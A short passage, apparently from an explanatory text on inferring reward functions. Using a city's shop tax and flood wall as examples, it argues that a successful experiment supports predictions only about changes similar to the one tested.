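A successful experiment supports using the inferred reward to predict the effects of changes similar to the one tested. If the city tried the tax on some of its shops, both models would predict the result correctly, but at least one would still be wrong about the flood wall.
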